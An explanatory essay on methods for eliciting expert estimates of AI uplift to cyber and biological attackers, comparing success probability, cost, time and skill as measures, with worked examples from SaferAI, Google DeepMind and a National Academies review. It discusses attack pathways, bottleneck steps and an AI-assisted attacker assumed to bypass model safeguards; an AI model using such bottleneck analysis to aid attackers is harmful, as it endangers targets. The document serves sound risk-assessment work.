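# Choosing What Quantity Experts Estimate About Attacker Steps

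## What experts are asked when they judge an attacker's step

People who assess the risk of a cyberattack, or of a plot to use a biological or chemical weapon, usually break the attack into the steps an attacker would have to complete and ask experts how hard each one is. When the concern is AI, they ask how hard each step would be without AI assistance and again with it, and they call the difference uplift.

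Demand for such estimates is growing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it to model systemic risks. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art in risk modeling. One unsettled choice is what "how hard" should mean. It could be a probability of success, a cost, a length of time, a number of failures or a level of skill.

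### Why assessors split an attack into steps

A step is one action that an attacker must complete on the way to causing harm. A pathway is the full set of steps, in order or in parallel, that leads to the harm. The approach of breaking a pathway into steps comes from nuclear engineering. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees (diagrams that work backwards from an accident to its causes) and event trees (diagrams that work forwards from a first failure to its consequences). The analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events that they could observe, estimated the probability of each, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident.

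Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the reasons for doing the same with attacks. An expert judging a whole ransomware campaign must keep many things in mind at once, and a narrower question is easier to answer. Dividing an attack into steps also helps identify the bottleneck, or rate-limiting step, which most limits whether, or how soon, the attacker completes the pathway. Defenders can spend their money there, and people who test AI models can build tests for the skills that step needs.

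Dividing a step more finely is not always better, though. An expert may have a good sense of how often a state-backed team gets into a network without knowing how often each route works. If the assessor lists the routes anyway, the list will miss some. Two experts may also picture different routes, and then their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step, and leave out actions that an attacker could skip.

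### Why the numbers come from experts

Ideally the assessor would look up how often each step succeeds, but that data is mostly unavailable, and Jackson and colleagues describe the gaps. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are good at showing that a capability exists but poor at showing how often it would work for an attacker. Incident records often confirm that an attack happened but give no detail on the tools, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, it also gets harder to observe what they could do without it for comparison.

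The shortage is worse for biological weapons than for cybercrime. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any quantitative threshold. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years does set an upper bound on the risk. But that bound applies to the whole pathway and to how many people try it, so an assessor cannot use it to identify which step stops attackers.

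Even the cyber figures are uncertain for individual steps. For a ransomware attack on a small company, Murray and colleagues put the attacker's chance of running code on the victim's machines at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warn that the source material is weak.

When data are lacking, assessors use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, and the uncertainty around them, from people who know the field. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which each expert first estimates alone, the group discusses the differences, each expert revises, and the organisers combine the revised figures. Elicitation does not fully make up for the missing data. Jackson and colleagues caution that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no evidence to calibrate on.

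### Five quantities an expert could estimate

Take a single step, getting into a company's computer network. An assessor could ask about it in at least five ways.

| Quantity | What the expert estimates | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | The chance that one attempt at the step succeeds (the per-attempt probability) | How likely is an attempt to get into the network to succeed? |
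| Cost | The labour and money the attacker spends on the step | How many person-days and how many dollars would it take to get in? |
| Time | The calendar time from starting the step to completing it | How many weeks would pass before the attacker got in? |
| Failed attempts | The number of tries that fail before one works | How many times would the attacker fail before getting in? |
| Minimum skill | The lowest level of expertise at which an attacker can complete the step | How much training would someone need to get in at all? |

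Effort and elapsed time are easy to confuse. Effort is the working time people spend on a step, measured in person-days. Elapsed time is calendar time, including waiting and failures. Five people who work for ten days put in 50 person-days. One person who sends a message and waits three months for a reply puts in almost no effort, but the elapsed time is three months.

Published studies have mostly used the first two rows. Murray and colleagues ask for probabilities. In one example, they name a benchmark task, suppose it is the hardest coding task an AI model can solve, and ask how likely a cybercrime group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead asked ten offensive-security experts to estimate the person-days and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of thirteen well-known attacks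 (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*).

The labels overlap in practice. For tests of AI models, Rodriguez and colleagues list time to completion, success rate and the capability level required as measures of cost reduction. These quantities are likely to move together, since a step that usually fails also tends to be slow and expensive, but they can diverge, as the example at the end of this section shows.

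### What the question has to fix

None of the sample questions in the table has a definite answer, because each leaves out conditions that the expert has to fill in. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about network security and still give very different numbers.

**The attacker.** Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, fix the attacker, the target and the type of attack before they ask experts anything. They take their attackers from RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Rodriguez and colleagues had their experts imagine a median-skilled cyber expert at Google, and then asked separately for the least that a sophisticated adversary might need. The two figures for the same phase can both be right because they describe different attackers.

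The attacker's progress so far also matters, because a team that has already completed one difficult piece of laboratory work is more likely than an average team to complete the next. In their biological model, Anterola and colleagues define the probability of each stage on the assumption that all earlier stages have succeeded. They also define it for a stated actor tier, which is a class of attackers defined by skill, money, people and time.

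The attacker's **resources** include money, staff, equipment and AI. In the cyber models of Murray and colleagues, the baseline attacker has no AI or gets negligible benefit from it. The AI-assisted attacker has complete access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying a model whose weights are public. An expert who assumed the safeguards would hold would be answering a different question and would give a lower estimate of uplift.

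**The defences.** The same study treats ransomware attacks on a small company and on a large one as separate scenarios, with the same attacker and method in both.

An attempt is one try at a step, with a stated start, end and test of success. Suppose each technique for getting into the network works 20% of the time, and an attacker can try three of them, independently, before the defenders react. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Two experts who agree on all of this will still give different answers if one counts each technique as an attempt (20%) and the other counts the whole episode (49%).

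Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking for one joint probability across every use of a tactic within an attack. They also treat each tactic as either a success or a failure, so the estimate depends heavily on how success is defined. A reviewer of one of their ransomware models remarked that an attacker who gets about 60% of the data they wanted often has enough for extortion. That result counts as a success if the test is "enough data to extort the victim", but as a failure if the test is "all the data".

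When an attacker who fails at preparation would never launch the attack, Murray and colleagues sometimes set the preparation step's probability to 100%. Instead, they count preparation failures as fewer attempts per attacker per year, a number they estimate separately.

The probability that an attacker completes a step depends on the time allowed. An attacker who makes one independent attempt a week, with a 20% chance each time, has a 20% chance of success after one week, 59% after four and 93% after twelve. A success curve gives the probability that a stated attacker completes a step as a function of the time or money allowed. An expert who is asked "How likely are they to get in?" has to give one point on that curve without being told which.

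A usable version of the first sample question might read as follows. Three people with ordinary technical training, $20,000 and no AI assistance try to get into the network of a 50-person company that runs standard antivirus software and has no security staff at night. An attempt starts when they choose the company and ends when they have working access or after four weeks, whichever comes first. What is the chance that it succeeds?

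The other four questions need equally careful conditions, but the conditions differ because an assessor cannot fix the quantity the expert is estimating. When asking about cost, the assessor has to leave the budget open and state how fast and how reliably the attacker must finish, since an attacker can often finish sooner by spending more. When asking about skill, the assessor has to leave the training open and define "can complete the step", for example, as one success in a hundred tries or one in two within a month.

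### Variation between attempts and the expert's own doubt

A well-specified question can still get an ambiguous answer if the expert replies with a range, because the range may combine two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation between attempts due to differences in attackers, targets and luck, and it would remain even if the expert knew the averages exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is the expert's uncertainty about what the average is, which better evidence reduces.

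Suppose an expert knows for certain that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If many attackers try independently until they succeed, 10% of them succeed on the first attempt and about 12% are still failing after twenty. If asked how many attempts it takes, she could truthfully say "anywhere from one to more than twenty". A colleague who knows less might put the success rate somewhere between 5% and 20%, which means an average of between 5 and 20 attempts. The two ranges look similar, but hers describes how the number of attempts varies from one attacker to the next, while his describes his uncertainty about the average.

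Murray and colleagues try to word their questions so that variation between attempts is kept separate from the expert's doubt about the mean. They tell their AI-simulated experts that the chance of success varies from one attempt to another with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and ask for the mean across all of those attempts. Each expert then gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the interval contains the true value. The interval is meant to capture only the expert's doubt about the mean.

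Asking for an average is easier when the quantity is a probability, which already summarises many attempts in one number. Durations, costs and counts of failures differ visibly from case to case, so an expert who answers "2 to 40 weeks" may well be describing the cases she remembers. An assessor who wants the average has to ask for it explicitly, and ask separately about the spread between attempts.

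### A three-step example

The following pathway is invented. The attacker is a team that includes a specialist, and the steps come in the order A, B, C. Costs cover both labour and purchases. An expert might supply the top four rows, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Step A | Step B | Step C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Time per attempt | 1 week | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
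| Cost per attempt | $2,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| Minimum skill | Specialist | General training | General training |
| Expected attempts | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Expected failed attempts | 1 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Expected time | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Expected cost | $4,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and E the expected number of attempts. The attacker always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker starts over, with E more attempts expected. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which simplifies to E = 1/p. For step B that is 1/0.1, or 10 attempts on average, of which 9 fail. At 2 weeks and $5,000 each, 10 attempts come to 20 weeks and $50,000. Step C needs only 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, but each one takes 20 weeks and $80,000, so the expected totals are 25 weeks and $100,000.

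The arithmetic assumes that the attacker keeps trying until the step succeeds, that a failure has no consequence beyond the wasted attempt, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. The last assumption can fail in either direction. Murray and colleagues observe that an attacker who has found one way to move through a network may reuse it, so later attempts go better. Or the 10% for step B might mean that one team in ten can do the step and succeeds every time, while the other nine never will. The average success rate on a first attempt would still be 10%, but the estimate of ten attempts would be wrong for every team.

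Under those assumptions, the bottleneck depends on what the assessor asks about. An assessor who asked for the probability of success or the number of failed attempts would pick step B. One who asked about time or cost would pick step C, which is the step most likely to succeed on any given try. One who asked about skill would pick step A, which is the quickest and cheapest.

Step A also shows how uplift can go unnoticed. Suppose an AI system allowed people with general training to perform step A as well as the specialist does. The success rate would still be 50%, the expected time 2 weeks, and the expected cost $4,000. Only the entry for minimum skill would change, but teams without a specialist could now follow the whole pathway.

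## The case for asking the probability of success

The fullest argument for asking about probability comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management and led the cyber models described above. Its researchers decided against the cost-based alternative, Google DeepMind's person-day estimates. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues call probability the "minimum common denominator". They argue that an assessor can always define probability explicitly, that it applies to more kinds of risk than cost does, and that it is easier to aggregate statistically. They also argue that estimating cost requires the assessor to convert between time, money and knowledge.

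### One unit for every attacker

Suppose a step takes either two months of a novice's time or one week of a specialist's. To compare the two, the assessor has to put a price on the specialist's week. A state laboratory that already employs specialists pays an ordinary salary, but a criminal gang would have to recruit one and might find nobody willing at any price. The estimated cost of the step therefore depends heavily on the price the assessor picks. Estimating the probability of success doesn't require such a price, and 30% means the same thing for the laboratory and the gang.

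The expert still has to do the conversion in her head, though. To give the gang a 30% chance, she weighs its time, money and knowledge against the difficulty of the step. The assessor gets an answer in a common unit but no record of how much each resource contributed. Probability can always be defined, but only after the assessor has fixed the attacker, the defences, the deadline and the test of success.

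A stronger argument for asking the probability of success is that it applies to more kinds of risk. The EU's Code of Practice covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. Asking for a price works for a ransomware gang, which runs a business, but works badly for a loss-of-control scenario, because there may be no human attacker deciding whether the attack is worth the money. Experts can estimate probabilities for any of the four, because each can be described as a chain of events that either happen or don't.

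So far, however, Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyber offence. Anterola and colleagues point out that biological panels have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. An expert can still state a probability for such attacks, but will have much less evidence to base it on.

SaferAI calculates the risk of a scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. If 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected damage is $2 million a year. Step probabilities are direct inputs to the 4%. An estimate in person-days can't be used until someone works out how a change in the effort an attack takes would affect the number of attackers or attempts. Murray and colleagues account for effort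 through those two factors. They regard estimates of probability and effort as complementary, and they concede that effort alone may give a simpler notion of uplift.

Researchers can also check probabilities against counts. If experts say 20%, about two attempts in ten should succeed. In an uplift study, where some people attempt a task with AI assistance and others without it, researchers can compare the two success rates with the experts' two estimates. Murray and colleagues say they want to register predictions before such studies run, though they note that it isn't always obvious how to turn a risk model's output into a prediction for an experiment.

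### How SaferAI asks the question

SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what cyberattackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, moving between machines and taking data out. The modellers leave out a tactic if failing at it would not clearly cause the attack to fail.

They then set a baseline probability for each remaining step, using incident reports, case studies and industry statistics, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the figures. To test whether this review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the written reasons for them. They told the reviewer that some values might be false, but not which ones. They cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he didn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle. They raised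 the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and he called that "a little high". They raised the third figure from 50% to 85%, and he thought that was too high and suggested 60%.

Murray and colleagues take the result as a sign that the process works, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one reviewer, who was forewarned. It does give some idea of the precision to expect, since the reviewer clearly rejected an error of 65 points but complained only mildly about an error of 20 points.

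Estimating the same steps with AI assistance is harder, because there are few records of attackers using a given model. SaferAI uses benchmark tasks in place of such records. One benchmark is Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which are security puzzles written for competitions. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

For each step, the experts see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they answer the kind of question described earlier, assuming that task is the hardest one the attacker's AI model can solve. "Can solve" means that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on this task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. The organisers encourage the experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, not only the skill the task tests.

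In the notation of the cyber report by Murray and colleagues, the expert estimates

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at the step in question, sᵢ₋₁ is success at the previous step, and B is the AI model's level on the benchmark. An expert who forgot the condition on the previous step, and pictured every group that ever sets out to attack a company, would give too low a figure for the late steps.

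Five tasks give five points on a curve relating benchmark score to probability of success, and the assessor interpolates between them. When a developer releases a new model, the assessor can look up its benchmark score and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

Each expert also gives the range and confidence level described earlier. Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. The range also helps the modellers estimate the mean. According to Murray and colleagues, the risk calculation needs the mean, but people asked for a best guess tend to report the value they find most likely. If an expert's best guess is 10% and her range runs from 5% to 50%, her mean is well above 10%, because the range stretches much further up than down. SaferAI fits a curve to her answers and works from that. Probabilities make the fitting easier,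 because the curve has to lie between 0 and 1. For a count of attackers or a sum of damages, the modellers have to estimate the limits as well.

Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. One ransomware model had ten factors with five tasks each, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and written reasons, in each of two rounds. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Their answers varied less for probabilities than for counts and damages, though Murray and colleagues warn that this may only be because a probability cannot go above 1.

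### What the 2025 pilot found

Before building full models, the researchers tried the method on a single step, malware development, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They chose this step because it depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks test. In their scenario, a cybercrime group attacks an S&P 500 company. The experts assumed that the attackers had already succeeded with their phishing emails and had full use of an AI model.

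The organisers supplied a baseline estimate, made by professional forecasters for another study, that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They held a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks. Experts spent half of each 15 minutes reading and making a first estimate, then discussed their answers in one of two discussion groups and revised them.

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

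These figures come from very few people. Of twenty experts invited, nine took part, and two of those left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded the answers of two who had misread what was being asked, which left five people on the three hardest tasks. The table gives their final answers, with means calculated from the published responses.

| Fastest human solve time of the hardest task the model can do | Group A | Group B | Mean |
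|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

On the hardest task, three experts answered 70% or more and two answered 38%. The headline range of 40–65% falls between the two groups, so it contains none of the five answers.

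The groups disagreed about how much a model's benchmark score shows about its usefulness to criminals. Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that real malware development is messier than a competition puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Asking about cost or time instead would not have removed this disagreement, because an expert who thinks puzzles are poor evidence of real ability would also expect small savings.

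Two of the five experts also gave a lower probability for the 2-hour task than for the 42-minute task. That makes no sense by the terms of the question, since a model that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. One of them explained that the longer task was more tedious than creative and tested a less useful skill. He was rating the usefulness of the task, but the question was about the overall ability of a model that could solve it.

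Other features of the workshop may also have affected the estimates. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Everyone started from the same supplied figure of 25%, which may have kept the lower estimates close to that figure. Participants also asked what defences to assume, how skilled the attacking group was with AI, and how long it had to succeed. The organisers concluded that scenarios need much more detail.

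The pilot is better evidence that experts can work through such a question than that their answers are accurate, because nobody knows the true success rate to check them against. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues lists as an open question whether even superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, can usefully estimate the probability that an AI capability gives meaningful uplift on a given attack step.

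AI models have also moved a long way along the curve. The best models solved about 20% of Cybench around the time of the pilot. By late 2025, according to Murray and colleagues, they solved 55–60%. The 30–35% estimate was therefore out of date within the year, and the upper half of the curve, where the two groups disagree most, became the part that matters. The pilot's hardest task ranks 36th of the 40 by human solve time, so a model that solved them in order would reach it with a score of 90%. The curve also stops at the last task. Once a model solves every task, an assessor can't tell from its score whether it is barely good enough to do so or far better.

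### When AI makes a step faster but no more likely to succeed

A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how much uplift it can show. If an attacker succeeds at a step 25% of the time without AI, assistance can at most quadruple the success rate. If the baseline is 90%, assistance can raise it by a factor of at most 1.11. If an AI system halves the time the 90% step takes, the attacker benefits, but an expert asked only for the probability of success has no reason to change her answer.

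SaferAI deals with this partly by not estimating uplift for steps with a baseline success probability of 85% or more, on the grounds that it would add little. That is reasonable for any one step, since the most its researchers could miss is a factor of 1.18, but it is less safe across a long attack. Five steps at 85% have a joint chance of 44%, so an AI system that made all five certain would more than double the attacker's overall chance of success.

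The model accounts for speed separately, in the number of attempts each attacker makes per year. Suppose an attack takes ten weeks, six of them spent on an easy step. If AI cuts that step to three weeks, the attack takes seven, and a group that attacks continuously can make 7.4 attacks a year instead of 5.2. The expected damage rises by about 43%, even though no step has become more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues report that one of their ransomware models predicts a rise in attacks per group large enough for threat-intelligence firms to notice, once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities.

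This is a good answer for the total risk from ransomware. It works less well for finding bottlenecks, because attempts per year is one number for the whole attack, and a rise doesn't show which step became faster. This approach also assumes that the attacker will use the time saved to attack again. A group planning a single biological attack might instead finish sooner, or before the police find it, and an estimate of attempts per year would show neither.

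The pilot suggests that the problem also arises at steps well below the ceiling. One expert wrote that, on the easiest task, the model would save the attacker some preparation time but add nothing to the skills they probably had already. His final estimate was 28%, against a baseline of 25%. Another expert expected minor tasks to go faster, thought this unlikely to affect success, and also settled on 28%. Both expected a gain in speed, but because the pilot covered only one step, they had nowhere to record it.

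An assessor can make the probability of success depend on speed by setting a deadline. If AI lets the attacker from the previous section make two independent attempts a week instead of one, each with a 20% chance of success, the attacker is more likely to succeed by the deadline.

| Time allowed | Chance of success at one attempt a week | Chance of success at two attempts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 59% | 83% |
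| 12 weeks | 93% | 99.5% |

The faster pace adds 24 points when the deadline is four weeks but fewer than 7 when it is twelve, so the same AI system looks important or trivial depending on the deadline the assessor chose. The deadline should therefore come from something in the scenario, such as how long the attacker's money lasts or how soon the defenders will fix the weakness. If no such limit exists, it is better to estimate the time saved directly. An assessor who sets a deadline and also raises the number of attempts per year has to avoid counting the same saving twice.

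### One number for repeated uses of a tactic

In a large network, an attacker may have to move from one machine to another many times. Murray and colleagues ask for one joint probability per tactic to keep the question simple, and they acknowledge that this loses some accuracy.

An attacker might have to make five moves, the first with an 80% chance of success. If each later move is a new problem with the same odds, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the attacker can reuse the method that worked the first time, so that each later move succeeds 98% of the time, the chance is 0.8 × 0.98⁴, or 74%. An expert who gives a single number for all five moves has to decide which case is closer to the truth and do the multiplication in her head. Two experts who agree that the first move has an 80% chance could give estimates for all five that are 41 points apart without finding out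 why.

Whether the attacker can reuse a method also matters for uplift. Suppose AI raises the chance of finding a working method from 80% to 90%. If the attacker has to find a new method for each of five moves, the joint probability rises from 33% to 59%. If one method works for all five, it rises from 74% to 83%. The final model shows only the joint figures, so a reader can't tell whether defenders should concentrate on stopping the first move or on preventing the attacker from reusing a method.

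Murray and colleagues considered building a full attack tree, a diagram of every route through a particular network. They rejected it because no single network represents all the others, data at that level is sparse, and the tree might need more estimates than any panel could supply. As a compromise, they split a tactic into techniques when AI is likely to affect those techniques differently, and they state how the techniques combine. The attacker may need all of them, may be able to try each in turn until one works, or may have to commit to one.

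The joint number is enough for an estimate of total risk, provided the experts get it right, because the calculation only needs how often attackers succeed overall. An assessor looking for the bottleneck could ask two or three follow-up questions about the tactics that matter most, such as how likely the first use is to succeed and how much easier it makes the next. Switching from probability to another quantity wouldn't help by itself, because a figure in person-days for "moving through the network" also combines the five moves.

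### Attackers who change their plans

Step probabilities come from the analysis of reactor accidents, but attackers, unlike faulty valves, look for another way to succeed when defenders block one. The best-known version of this criticism concerns the biological threat risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security produced in 2006. The department used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents and asked experts for the probabilities at each branch, including those where terrorists decide what to do.

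A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment and in 2008 advised the government not to base decisions on it. The committee found mathematical errors and needless complexity, but its more fundamental objection was to how the assessment treated terrorists' decisions. The probabilities were based on past events, even though terrorists plan ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they see. The committee argued that for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary picks a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

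In a simple example, an attacker can take route X, which succeeds 30% of the time, or route Y, which succeeds 20% of the time. Experts estimate from past attacks that there is a 70% chance the attacker takes X, so the estimated chance of a successful attack is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 20%, or 27%. The defender then spends heavily on defending route X and cuts its success rate to 5%. If the assessor leaves the 70% unchanged, the estimate falls to 9.5%. But an attacker who notices the new defences will take route Y, and the true figure is 20%. The assessor has overstated the benefit of the defences by assuming that the attacker would still choose X 70% of the time.

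*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a National Academies report, proposes several remedies. One is a decision tree in which the analyst replaces each guess about the terrorist's choice with the option that does the most expected damage. Another is a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the best response, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The chapter also suggests game theory and exercises in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

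Analysts can still ask experts for the probability that a step succeeds. The committee objected to experts guessing what the attacker will choose. After the attacker chooses, the outcome is still uncertain, and the committee concluded that probability theory is suited to describing that uncertainty and that no alternative is needed. Its decision tree keeps expert probabilities for chance events and changes only how it handles decisions.

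Most of SaferAI's step questions fall on the acceptable side of this line, because experts estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed once it has reached a given point. Asking about a whole tactic even helps. The joint number doesn't show some details, but part of what it combines is the attacker's freedom to adapt. An expert who estimates the chance of getting in by any route can allow for an attacker who switches when one route closes, which she couldn't do if the model had fixed the route in advance.

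The criticism applies more directly to SaferAI's other inputs. The experts estimate how many groups attempt an attack and how often, both of which the attackers decide. Murray and colleagues expect that more attackers would try if the chance of success rose, but their model doesn't link the two. They also tend to select scenarios that were common in the past. The success rates become outdated as attackers and defenders react to each other. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues cite a ransomware group that was known for both stealing and encrypting victims' files, and now increasingly just steals them. Murray and colleagues expect to have to update their models constantly and retire some.

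Extra attempts per year can stand for faster work in a ransomware model, where one more attack changes little, but not in a model of biological attacks. The Department of Homeland Security had included a stage for repeated attacks in its assessment, and the committee wanted it removed because a first biological attack would change every assumption in the assessment.

To make the attacker's choice an output, an assessor needs to know the probability that each option would succeed and the harm or profit that success would bring the attacker. But an attacker with limited means can't take every promising option, which is why the committee's three-stage model includes limits on the terrorists' capital and technology. To apply those limits, an assessor who has only probabilities also needs to estimate how much capital and technology each option would require.

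## The case for asking what a step costs in labour and money

An assessor who knows what each step costs can work out which attackers can afford it. Cost is central to the framework that Rodriguez and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could drastically cut the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare expertise. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for instance, can take months of expert research, and such costs have largely limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If AI does part of the work, poorer groups can attempt the same attacks, and rich ones can attempt more of them.

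Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking these costs the way a statistics office measures inflation, by pricing the same basket of household goods every year. Their "basket of cyber goods" would contain typical attacks, and assessors would price each stage again as AI models improve. The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, after analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To set starting prices for the index, they ran a survey to estimate what each stage costs without AI.

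### Pricing thirteen past attacks

The survey covered thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the Equifax data breach. Rodriguez and colleagues divided each attack into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of intrusions from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

The ten Google experts each assessed two attacks. For every phase, they read a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved, then estimated the person-days and expenses a median-skilled colleague would need to repeat it without AI. They gave ranges and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The survey included the separate minimum for a sophisticated adversary to avoid assuming that the original attackers' mistakes would be repeated.

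Seven attacks had two estimators, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. The other six had only one, and a second expert commented anonymously on the estimates.

The organisers converted person-days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share of the attack's total cost. They called a phase a bottleneck if its share was at least 10%.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
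|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects the target | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Triggers it | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Sets up a channel for giving orders | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
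| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or sabotages | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |

Weaponization was the most common bottleneck, and its average cost equaled about five months of one person's work at the survey's salary. In the major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases.

The last row depends heavily on one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the average cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share from 17.6% to 11%. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks. If so, the final phase must have made up about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds. An assessor describing a typical attack has good reason to leave SolarWinds out or use a median. She should be more reluctant to do so if she is worried about catastrophic attacks, because she is then trying to understand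 rare and very expensive operations.

The 10% rule is a loose definition of a bottleneck. If all seven phases cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The shares themselves are more informative, because a phase's share is the most AI could save by reducing that phase's cost. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost about 36% less, compared with only about 3% less if it made installation free.

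Shares alone can still mislead an assessor. If weaponization became free, delivery's share would rise from about 8% to 13%, and delivery would count as a bottleneck even though it was no harder than before. If AI halved the cost of every phase, the shares would stay the same, but an attacker could afford twice as many attacks.

The survey's cost estimates for each phase also covered only attacks carried out without AI. To see where AI might help, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed, on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11 of them, including 40% of those on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues associate avoiding detection and attribution, its best skill, mainly with the installation and command-and-control phases, which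 together made up less than 10% of the average attack's cost.

These solve rates don't show how much money an attacker would save. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save a criminal months of work, or almost nothing if the hard part of the job is in the other 70%. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring the time and expertise that AI saves, but they report solve rates. To estimate uplift in person-days or dollars, they would have to ask the experts to estimate the labour and cost of the same phases again for an attacker with a specified AI model.

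### From effort to money

The idea of measuring security by what an attacker must spend is more than thirty years old. Reliability engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed using the attacker's effort instead of time when failures are deliberate. Time works badly in that case because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

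They used "effort" to cover money, elapsed time and the attacker's experience and ability, as well as person-days. One of their examples is a bribe, which takes almost no time to offer but whose chance of success depends on its size.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, they define

R(e) = P(E > e)

as the probability that the system is still secure after an attacker has spent e. The success curve described earlier is 1 − R(e), with effort in place of time. Littlewood and colleagues didn't claim to know its shape. An attacker who tries her most promising ideas first gets less and less for each further dollar, but one who learns from her failures may get more.

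They also doubted that R(e) always falls to zero, because some systems might withstand unlimited spending. Suppose half of all attempts to breach a system would succeed for under $10,000, but 20% would fail however much the attacker spent. The average cost of a breach would then be infinite, which is useless to a defender. It makes more sense for an assessor to ask how much an attacker must spend to have a stated chance of success, such as 50%.

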